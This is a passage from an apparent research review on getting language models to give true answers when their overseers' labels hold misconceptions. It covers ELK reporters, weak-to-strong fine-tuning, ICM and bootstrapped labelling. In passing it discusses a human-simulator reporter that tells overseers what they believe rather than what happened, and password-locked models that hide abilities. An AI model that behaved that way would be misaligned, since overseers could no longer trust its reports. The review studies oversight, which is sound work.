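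They are more hopeful about penalising computation time. The human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion for every question, but the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the network has already done. This advantage could grow with the size of the network. It disappears if the training questions are easy enough for the human simulator to answer with little computation, so the penalty would need a carefully chosen set of hard questions.

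The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the network. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the network's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers would vary a lot but still be no guide to what really happened.

The reply is also weaker for language models because they have already learned a great deal about popular beliefs. Christiano and colleagues accept that a reporter could reuse what a network already represents about people instead of building its own model of them. An honest reporter would then be little or no simpler than one that reports what people believe.

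The reply is stronger when the overseer is a smaller language model, because pretraining does little to teach the student that model's errors. This may be why larger students copied fewer of them.

### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations and found that students copied errors they could represent but not random ones. A third condition combined the two kinds of error. The overseer could use only 300 of the features available to the student, and the researchers then flipped some of the overseer's labels at random. The student's accuracy was close to the overseer's accuracy before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, so a student can be more accurate than its labels and still share its overseer's misconceptions.

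They also fine-tuned language models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Starting from gold labels, they flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of a weak overseer. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where a gold-trained copy of the student was least confident
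- on the questions that this copy got right with most confidence

On the three datasets shown, PGR varied greatly across these label sets and the weak overseer's own labels. When the errors were on the longest questions, and so followed a very simple rule, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving until the end of training.

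An overseer could try to avoid errors by labelling only the questions it is sure of, which is the first training method that Christiano and colleagues consider. Burns and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and testing them on hard ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles, where an overseer would most need help, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

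None of these error patterns came from people. Burns and colleagues point out that models generalise well from random errors, but that such errors have little in common with human mistakes. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say. They also expect that if two models are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating its overseer will generalise worse. Human overseers probably fall between the weak models of the main experiments and the extreme case in which each question included the overseer's verdict, but nobody knows where.

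### When another feature is more salient than truth

A model may also fail to settle on truth when no overseer has misled it. Canavan and colleagues tested this with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. For each problem, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution, along with the claim that the first was more correct than the second. It had to answer "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning.

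In separate experiments, the researchers added one of three irrelevant features to these questions:

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A sentence reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
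| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present | Stayed within 2 points |

The feature was randomly assigned to one of the solutions, so it carried no information about which was correct. A model that always agreed with the professor would be right half the time.

The methods included zero-shot prompts, prompts with random labels, and bootstrapped prompts, which use the model's own verdicts from earlier rounds. Prompts with gold labels served as a ceiling, because a real overseer may not have such labels. The other methods fitted linear probes to the model's activations. Some needed no labels, and others learned from labels for an easier task, such as comparing two numbers.

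Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement did most harm because it is the most salient of the three features. This is reasonable, but their only measure of its salience is the harm it did, so the experiment doesn't test the explanation independently. The endorsement also differs in kind from the other features, because a professor's opinion is normally good evidence about a mathematics problem and exclamation marks are not. A model that gives weight to the professor may be aiming at the truth and trusting a bad source, or it may have mistaken the task for predicting what the professor would say. These are different failures, but they produce the same wrong answers here.

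False statements in a prompt can also mislead chat models. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), adding misinformation to the questions lowered GPT-4o-mini's factual accuracy from 98.0% to 85.6%. Instructing the model to correct errors raised it only to 88.2%. Fine-tuning the model on examples that begin by correcting a false statement raised it to 95.7%, but writing such examples requires knowing which statements are false.

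### Political leaning and factual correctness

The second test in Canavan and colleagues' study is closer to the problem of judging claims. It uses LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. The researchers asked two questions about the same statements, whether each was politically left-wing and whether it was factually correct.

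Every method's answers matched the political-leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the question was about political leaning, and most methods' answers still did when the question was about factual correctness. The only exception was a group of methods that combined many probes, each based on one of the main directions in which the model's activations vary. Stating the task in plain words was therefore not enough to make the model perform it. This limits the advice, based on the work of Yoo and colleagues, that an overseer unsure of the labels should state the question in full.

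The same thing happened with a dataset of comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched its toxicity at least as well as its explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception this time. Since a different method succeeded on each dataset, an overseer without correct labels could not know in advance which one to use.

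*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same research by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), describes a related failure in the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and ideally the model would have been unsure about the opinions. With bootstrapped prompting, it marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct. No person had supplied any of these labels, so a model can develop a consistent pattern of doubtful judgments without an overseer to imitate.

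These experiments measure how readily a base model picks up something other than truth, and an overseer's misconceptions would add to that tendency. In a gold prompt for the mathematics problems, about half of the correct verdicts contradict the professor, which gives the model evidence against simply following the professor. If an overseer always believed the professor, every verdict in the prompt would agree with the professor. Canavan and colleagues did not test such prompts.

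They also did not test fine-tuning, or any method for training a strong model on a weak one's labels, so their results show a weakness of prompts and probes but do not show that fine-tuning avoids it. Fine-tuning on correct labels would give a model many more examples in which political leaning doesn't predict truth. Fine-tuning on labels from a politically biased overseer would instead reward the model for confusing the two.

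### Fine-tuning on human misconceptions

Most experiments with real human misconceptions come from research on education. Developers of tutoring software want models that make the same mistakes as pupils, so that they can test the software without a classroom. An overseer wants a model to avoid such mistakes, but these experiments still indicate how easily each method leads a model to copy people's errors.

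Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion weights on algebra mistakes taken from studies of pupils' errors. For example, a pupil may multiply only the first term in a bracket and turn $3(2x + 5)$ into $6x + 5$. A program generated equations of 16 types, with step-by-step solutions that were either correct or contained one of 20 such mistakes. The researchers first trained each model on correct solutions until it solved at least 90% of the equations, so they knew it had the skill before they introduced a misconception.

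They then trained each model on between 100 and 3,200 examples of a single misconception. As the number of examples grew, the models made the mistake more often and also got worse at types of equation it didn't apply to. For instance, training on a mistake about brackets could make a model worse at equations without brackets. This is worse than faithfully imitating a pupil with only that misconception, who would still solve the other equations.

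Adding correct solutions to the training data largely repaired the damage to the other types, even with only one correct solution for every four mistaken ones. But the models still applied the misconception in 90–95% of relevant cases. This mixture of correct and mistaken solutions resembles what a real overseer would supply, since someone with a misconception is usually right about everything else. The correct labels seem to teach the model where the misconception applies, so it imitates the overseer more accurately.

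However, models trained on ten misconceptions at once learned all ten, given enough examples, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between many kinds of mistake helps a model distinguish right from wrong reasoning. If so, a model can learn what an overseer would say without losing the ability to give the right answer, provided the prompt makes clear which to produce. An ordinary set of labels from a mistaken overseer does not include this information.

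The models learned these misconceptions only from full solutions. When the training data contained just the wrong final answers, they reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time, and some mistakes less than 1% of the time, even after up to 1,600 examples. A wrong final number doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Labels such as "True" and "False" don't contain steps either, but a model can learn from them that an overseer believes popular myths without reconstructing a faulty procedure. It only needs to recognise the myths, which pretraining has probably taught it to do.

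### Fine-tuning and prompting on pupils' errors

The closest thing to a comparison of the two methods on real human errors is Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. They used about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on mathematics problems. A model had to produce the pupil's next message. Whenever the real pupil had made an error, another model judged whether the simulated pupil had made the same one. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on 1,147 of the conversations and prompted two larger commercial models:

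| Model and method | Made the same error as the pupil | Matched the pupil in being right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 8.2% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 6.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4.1, one example conversation in the prompt | 3.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 2.2% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, instructions and reasoning | 0.9% | 58.7% |

The fine-tuned models reproduced pupils' errors two to two and a half times as often as GPT-4.1 did when prompted with an example conversation. They were no better at predicting whether the pupil would be right, so their advantage was in matching the pupils' particular mistakes. This fits the expectation that models learn more of an overseer's errors from fine-tuning than from prompting, but the comparison is far from even. The prompted models were different and more capable, and the prompt held one conversation while fine-tuning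 used more than a thousand. The prompted models were also instructed to behave like a pupil, whereas an overseer would ask for the truth.

Even the best imitator missed more than nine errors in ten. One pupil's next mistake is hard to predict, so many real human errors may look almost random to a model. Errors that many people share should be easier to learn. The experiment didn't separate shared errors from individual ones, which matters for any overseer who collects labels from many people, because combining the labels would remove individual slips and leave the shared misconceptions.

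Prompting can also reproduce a wrong answer without the misconception behind it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) prompted seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, to play a pupil who had given a particular wrong answer. A simulated teacher then addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed an unrelated misconception, or only told the pupil that the answer was wrong. A pupil who held the misconception should change the answer mainly in the first case. The models changed their answers at nearly the same rate in all three cases.

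These models were given only one wrong answer, and the prompt didn't name the misconception. A prompted model may imitate better with more information. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts represent a pupil's understanding more faithfully when they include examples of both rules the pupil has mastered and rules the pupil has misunderstood. An overseer's labelled examples provide the same combination, since most of the labels are correct and the ones where the misconception applies are wrong.

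## How far does each method get without trustworthy labels?

An overseer who can't trust the available labels can discard them and have the model label the questions instead. The model's labels can then go into a prompt or serve as training data. If they work nearly as well as gold labels, the gold labels probably added little that the model didn't already know.

### Labels that predict each other

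Wen and colleagues developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the rest, on the assumption that correct labels should be easy to predict from one another. For example, given 100 claims correctly labeled true or false, a model can infer that the labels depend on whether the claims are true and use this to predict the next label, which it couldn't do if the labels were random.

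The first part of its score is called mutual predictability. For a set $D$ of labelled examples, ICM hides each label in turn, puts all the other examples in the prompt, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

On its own, this score has a loophole. If every example has the label "True", the model can predict each label easily, as it did when every example in Liu's prompts said "cat". The second part of the score, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, therefore counts contradictions. The rules are simple ones, for instance that two solutions to a problem can't both be right if their final answers differ. The full score is

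$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ was normally 50.

Take four claims: (1) the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, (2) it is not visible from the Moon, (3) Los Angeles gets less rain than Boston, and (4) Los Angeles gets more rain than Boston. The rule is that claims 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. With invented but plausible probabilities, three possible labellings score as follows:

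| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, True, False (all correct) | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False (misconception) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 | −1.83 | 0 | −91.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.91, 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 | −0.38 | 4 | −22.9 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The correct labels score highest, but only narrowly. If the model had given each label in the last row a probability of 0.92, that row would have scored −20.7, the highest score, despite its contradictions. The penalty is small compared with the first term, which may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone still left many contradictions. They added a separate step to repair them.

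The misconception scores badly here because it conflicts with the correct labels on rainfall. The score could be much higher in a set made up mostly of popular myths, labelled as most people would label them, because the myths would help to predict each other and the formula has no term for truth.

With 2,560 claims there are far too many labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

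1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, favouring those with a logical link to examples already labelled, and gives it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the current ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and adopts the best if that raises the score.
4. It keeps the result if the overall score has risen. If the score has fallen by $\Delta$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

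A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some of these changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck. The search can also revisit examples that already have labels.

Suppose the random start marks claims 1 and 3 "True". The model then marks claim 2 "True" as well, which contradicts claim 1. ICM compares "True, False" with "False, True" for claims 1 and 2 and picks the second, which fits better with the correct label on claim 3. This corrects a mistake in the starting labels, and claim 4 gets "False" in the same way.

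Wen and colleagues tested how much the initial labels matter by making them all wrong. Accuracy on a set of common misconceptions dropped only moderately. Labelling every example at the start, whether at random or with the model's zero-shot answers, often left the search stuck with poor labels.

### How ICM compares with gold labels

The two main tests with gold labels used 2,560 training examples each. In GSM8K, a Llama model with 8 billion weights judged whether solutions to mathematics word problems were correct. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judged proposed answers. These are the accuracies, in percent:

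| Dataset | No examples | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |

On both datasets, the gain from fine-tuning on the model's own labels was about one point smaller than the gain from gold labels. ICM labels also beat human labels on the Alpaca response pairs discussed earlier. On TruthfulQA, the smaller Llama did moderately worse with ICM labels than with gold labels, so ICM seems to depend on how much the model knows.

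TruthfulQA is the most interesting case for an overseer with misconceptions. A model that labelled answers by popularity would do badly on it, so the 70-billion-parameter model must have labelled them by something much closer to truth. But part of its success may be due to a flaw in the consistency rule, which gave the search some information about the correct labels.

In many-shot prompts, ICM labels gave substantially better results on every dataset than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy, so the models weren't simply insensitive to label errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM labels did better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

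That explanation makes sense because if a model wrongly believes a claim, ICM will probably label it wrongly, but the model would have got similar claims wrong anyway. A random error is more likely to fall on a claim the model understands, where it contradicts the rest of the prompt. Patterned errors are therefore not always worse than random ones. They do most harm when they steer the model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given, as an overseer's misconception can. The test used only prompts, so we don't know whether fine-tuning would show the same difference.

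Prompt length also limits ICM, because all the labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. For longer examples, Wen and colleagues use a version that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. It labels everything once, divides the data into parts, trains a model on all the parts but one, and has that model relabel the part left out. Both in-context learning and fine-tuning can therefore be used to make labels predict each other.

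"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tests ICM on the data that Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 of the nearly 400,000 examples, and a reward model trained on those 6,000 then labelled the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. A chatbot trained with the final reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. But the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much longer training and a stronger reward model, won 92% against the same human-supervised chatbot.

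*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), by an independent group, applies ICM to moral judgements. ICM's labels agreed with people's verdicts on everyday conduct at least 81% of the time in all four models tested, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. The gains were smaller on questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved only from 52% to 60%. Because the gold labels are people's judgements, the experiment can't show whether ICM avoids mistakes that most people make.

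### Which parts of the method matter

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked which parts of ICM produce these results. They built simpler methods from four of its parts: randomly labelled examples, reuse of the model's own answers, a preference for confident answers, and logical consistency. They left out the direct search for mutually predictable labels. They used the same datasets and Llama models as Wen and colleagues, but removed a stray space from the end of the prompts. Words rarely follow a stray space in Llama's training data, so the models had predicted a number instead of "True" or "False".

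A prompting method's score is the fraction it recovers of the gap between the model's zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy with many gold-labelled examples. This resembles the PGR, but the floor is the model's own zero-shot accuracy because there is no overseer.

**Random labels.** The simplest method puts two examples in the prompt and randomly labels one "True" and the other "False". This recovered 53–93% of the gap, which supports Min and colleagues' 2022 argument, at least for these tasks. Llama's zero-shot accuracy was often near chance, so the examples may have helped mainly by clarifying the task or correcting a bias towards one answer.

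But the benefit differed a lot between datasets. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one point of its accuracy with gold labels. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, but never beyond about 61%, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. With gold labels, accuracy kept rising until it reached about 68% with 16 examples, so random labels provided only about 10 of the 17 points gained with gold labels.

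**Bootstrapping.** To get past that limit, the researchers used the model's answers from one round as the labels for the next. The model first answers a random set of questions with no examples. Eight of those answers, four "True" and four "False", go into each prompt for a second set of questions. The answers from the second round then label the 128 examples in the test prompt. If each round is a little more accurate than the last, the labels improve without anyone correcting them.

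Here are the results by dataset:

| Dataset | Random labels in the prompt | The model's own answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | About as good as gold labels | Little left to gain |
| GSM8K | About 61%, against 68% with gold labels | Much improvement only after two rounds |
| TruthfulQA | About 13 points better than no examples | Closer to gold labels with each round |
| Author gender | Clearly worse than no examples | As good as gold labels after one round |

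On the author gender dataset, random labels made the model less accurate than it was with no examples, so the 53–93% range can't include this dataset. The model was already right about 75% of the time with no examples and reached about 78% with gold labels, so random labels could raise accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot.

Using only the most confident answers as labels helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but over several rounds it was not much better than choosing answers at random.

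**Consistency.** The other thing that helped was making the answers agree with each other. Suppose the model scores three solutions to the same problem, where a positive score means "True". Two solutions give the answer 50 and score 0.6 and −0.1, while the third gives 40 and scores 0.2. Labeled separately, they would be "True", "False" and "True", which can't be right. The method goes by the highest score, so it labels both solutions that give 50 "True" and the other one "False". This changes two of the three labels without any new information about which answer is correct.

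This correction can be applied only to the training questions, because at test time a user may have just one answer to check and nothing to compare it with. Combining the correction with bootstrapping recovered 83–100% of the gap for prompting.

In the fine-tuned version, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and labels the next 512 with its updated weights, until it has gone through the data three times. Training on labels from bootstrapping and consistency recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels, compared with 62–96% for labels from randomly labelled prompts. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot answers made consistent nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels by itself.

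Each percentage is relative to what the same method achieves with gold labels, and those ceilings differ, so the higher percentages for fine-tuning don't show that it is better than prompting when neither uses labels. Both methods can get most of the way to their own ceilings on these datasets.

The supervisor of this work commented under Wen and colleagues' forum post that the follow-up had made them more sceptical of the importance of searching for mutually predictable labels, and another researcher replicating ICM found consistency to be a much larger factor. But bootstrapping picks each label by conditioning on earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predictable from each other even without a search. The experiments therefore show that a compute-intensive search for mutual predictability adds little on these datasets, not that mutual predictability itself is unimportant.

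### When most random labels are wrong

All four of these tasks have two possible answers, so about half of the random labels are right by chance. In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier form of bootstrapping on tasks with many more possible answers. They started with random labels, had the model label a set of texts, kept its most confident answers, and used those as examples in the next round, for four rounds.

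On two tasks with 28 and 77 possible labels, Llama-3-8B had an average F1 score of 21.4 with no examples. Sixteen randomly labelled examples cut the score to 2.5, and it fell further as more were added. The score was 29.1 with gold labels and 33.4 with bootstrapping, despite bootstrapping starting from the random labels. Bootstrapping used examples the model had labelled confidently, and these may work better than gold-labelled texts picked at random.

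The method could also recover from bad reasoning. In another test, the starting examples were worked solutions to math problems with the steps out of order. Llama's accuracy was 44.3% without examples and 25.9% with these, but it rose to 51.8% after four rounds. When the steps were unrelated to the problem, however, accuracy started at 3.9% and never recovered. Bootstrapping seems able to repair wrong answers as long as the examples still make the task clear.

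### What no method can find without labels

Wen and colleagues invented the preference for poems about the sun to make their own method, ICM, fail, and it did no better than guessing. A better search would not have helped, because the instruction was only to judge which poem was better, and nothing in it or in the poems shows that the sun matters. The model can surely recognise a poem that mentions the sun, but the only evidence that it should look for one is in the labels, and an overseer who discards them all to get rid of the errors loses that evidence too.

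*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of this limit. In methods like ICM, the supervision comes from the pretrained model, whose predictions act as a prior over possible labellings. Searching for coherent labels amounts to preferring labellings that are easy to describe under this prior. The worst-case accuracy guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. For the sun poems, the prior has no connection to that process. When a misconception is widespread in the pretraining text, the prior might favour it.

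Shrivastava and colleagues also see no strong reason to expect their simpler methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from a powerful model, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. Most such methods failed when Canavan and colleagues introduced features more salient than truth.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, as a real collection probably would be. They measured how well each method ranked safe commands above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. No method that learned from the unlabelled commands scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labels for an easy task, comparing numbers, scored 0.87 with the larger Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one. An overseer without labels can't measure accuracy, so in practice nobody would notice such a failure.

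### Leakage and trouble with replication

The TruthfulQA results need a correction that the results on the other datasets don't. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA depends on the gold labels. Answers to the same question must get the same verdict if their gold labels match, and opposite verdicts if they don't. Wen and colleagues instead describe the rule as forbidding two different answers to a question from both being correct.

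For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same gold label. A model might be unsure about Saint Petersburg, but it can rule out London, which is a capital. Once it marks London "False", the rule marks Saint Petersburg "False" as well. The search has used the fact that these answers share a gold label, which an overseer without gold labels wouldn't know.

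Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to compare their results with the original ones, so the leak affects both studies. The leak probably doesn't fully explain ICM's 90.9%, because removing the consistency rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. But it makes the one-point difference from gold labels hard to interpret on the dataset most relevant to human misconceptions.

ICM has been hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed were the original ones. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 examples. On author gender, they peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team about similar problems. Stopping the search at the peak would not be legitimate, because finding the peak requires the gold labels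 that ICM is supposed to do without.

However, one member of the original team replicated the findings with separate code and a different model, and Alizadeh and colleagues got good results on moral judgements. ICM evidently can work, but an overseer can't rely on it or tell from the labels alone whether it has worked.

ICM also takes a lot of computation, because checking each new label means running the model once for every example already labelled. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping, which needs a fixed number of runs per example, labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

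### When fine-tuning starts to teach

With about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning on gold labels worked barely better than fine-tuning on labels the model had generated itself. This suggests that most of the improvement from gold labels came from eliciting the model's existing ability to judge the solutions.

When Shrivastava and colleagues used all the available training data for GSM8K and Alpaca, about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points, but most of the label-free methods they tried did not improve. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling all the examples once, instead of relabelling them during training, prevented the collapse, but the extra examples still didn't improve accuracy. They didn't run ICM at this scale.

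They attribute this to larger training runs teaching the model something new. If so, a model's own labels, which contain only what the model already knows, can't replace good external ones beyond a certain point.

A test by Wen and colleagues on newer models supports this. They trained reward models on 5,000 response pairs, labelled either by ICM or by people whose work met the standard for Anthropic's commercial models. ICM labels worked slightly better than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 66% after training on the human labels. Good labels helped the more capable model most on these sets, which suggests that stronger models don't always need less supervision. But both models did worse with only 512 human labels than with 5,000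 ICM labels.

Neither result proves that the extra accuracy came from new knowledge. The model could already have had knowledge that its own labels failed to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models had this kind of hidden ability, and weak demonstrations often recovered only part of it. It is safer to infer that a model that does well after training only on its own labels already knew most of the answers, apart from whatever the consistency rules contributed.

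A direct measure would help. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one that counts how much usable information a model takes in during training. Before training on each example, one records the loss $\ell$ on its label. The measure compares the total with what the final model would lose on the same number of new examples:

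$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose a model starts out guessing on 1,000 claims, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and ends with a loss of 0.2 bits. If the loss drops to 0.2 after the first 20 claims and stays there, the model has taken in about 20 × 0.8 = 16 bits. That looks like elicitation, since 16 bits can select a concept the model already has but can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 1,000 claims, the model ends with the same accuracy but has taken in about 400 bits, which looks more like teaching.

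The measure also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Completely random labels take 1 bit each to encode both before and after training, so the model learns nothing from them that it can use on new examples. But if the test labels come from an overseer with a misconception, the misconception counts as information gained, so the test still needs gold labels.

Nobody seems to have calculated this for the runs with 2,000 and 30,000 gold labels, although doing so would be a good test of Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation. Until then, the size of the dataset is only a rough guide. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on examples isn't automatically elicitation, because good enough demonstrations can teach the model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. A large set of mistaken labels can teach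 the model an overseer's errors in the same way.

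## Can fine-tuning be protected from the overseer's errors?

The two main ways to protect fine-tuning from wrong labels are to change the training so that the student's answers can differ from the overseer's, and to repair the labels first, often by prompting the student itself. Both usually rely on the student's own predictions, so they can't correct a mistake that the student also makes. If the student has learned that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the right answer has to come from another source. The outcome is harder to predict when the student has learned both the truth and a common misconception.

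### Rewarding the student for its own verdicts

Burns and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own verdicts. Let $f$ be the probability that the student gives to "True", and $f_w$ the probability that the overseer gives to it. Let $\hat f$ be the student's current verdict, rounded to 1 for "True" or 0 for "False". With CE standing for the cross-entropy loss, the student minimises

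$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

This is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on a blended label, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. Suppose the student gives the Great Wall claim a probability of 0.1 and the overseer is certain it is true. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 1, with a gradient of size 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the blended label is 0.25 and the gradient shrinks to 0.15. Even if the student fits this label perfectly, it still answers "False".

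The student must first learn what the task is, so $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The overseer's labels therefore have the most influence at the beginning. If the student learns a misconception in that period, the extra term will later make it more confident in that misconception.

The rounding also needs a cut-off. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch falls above it, rather than fixing it at one half, because half of the correct answers in their datasets are "True". On other data, an overseer would have to estimate the share of "True" answers from its own labels, and would overestimate it if it marked too many claims "True". The method is also practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

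With the weakest overseer and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student repeated fewer of the overseer's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on. But smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, when the student and overseer were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with gold labels.

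Tests on open models have been less encouraging. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss left the student at 62.2%, below both plain fine-tuning (65.9%) and the overseer itself (64.9%). The loss did help on BoolQ when the overseer was better. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) found that a version of the loss never beat plain fine-tuning on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, whatever the number of labels. EleutherAI had also found little benefit at this scale. The large gain may depend on a gap between student and overseer that these experiments didn't reproduce.

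The confidence loss can protect a student that is confident in the right answer when the overseer is wrong, but not one that makes the same mistake as the overseer. When $f_w$ and $\hat f$ give the same wrong answer, training makes the student more confident in it. The loss also gives little protection when the overseer's errors are very easy to predict. When Burns and colleagues put the overseer's verdict into every question, average PGR with the confidence loss was 4.6% (± 10.8 points). The student had probably learned to copy the overseer's verdicts before the extra term could take effect.

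### Stopping early and other restraints

Students often learn the task before they learn the overseer's errors, so one could stop training before they learn the errors. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because finding the point of peak accuracy requires gold labels.

An overseer without gold labels can hold out some weak labels and stop fine-tuning when the student agrees with them most. This works if the errors are random. With a random error rate $e$, a student with accuracy $a$ agrees with a share $e + (1-2e)\,a$ of the labels. At 30% errors, a student that is right 90% of the time agrees with 66% of the labels, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 62%, so the more accurate student still agrees more. But if the 30% are popular misconceptions, a student that always gives the true answer agrees with 70% of the labels, while one that perfectly imitates the overseer agrees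 with all of them and is selected instead.

The results fit this reasoning. On the language tasks, using the weak labels to choose when to stop raised PGR by about 5 points, while stopping at the peak measured by gold labels would have raised it by about 15. For students much larger than their overseers, choosing when to stop with gold labels instead of weak ones gave an advantage of about 15 points. The confidence loss reduced that advantage to about 5.

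Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to keep the student from copying the overseer's errors. Stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA, averaging the weights over training and losses designed for noisy labels brought no clear improvement, though they did not tune each method carefully. Training only on the labels the overseer was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. An overseer can also be very confident in a misconception, and this filter would then keep the wrong labels.

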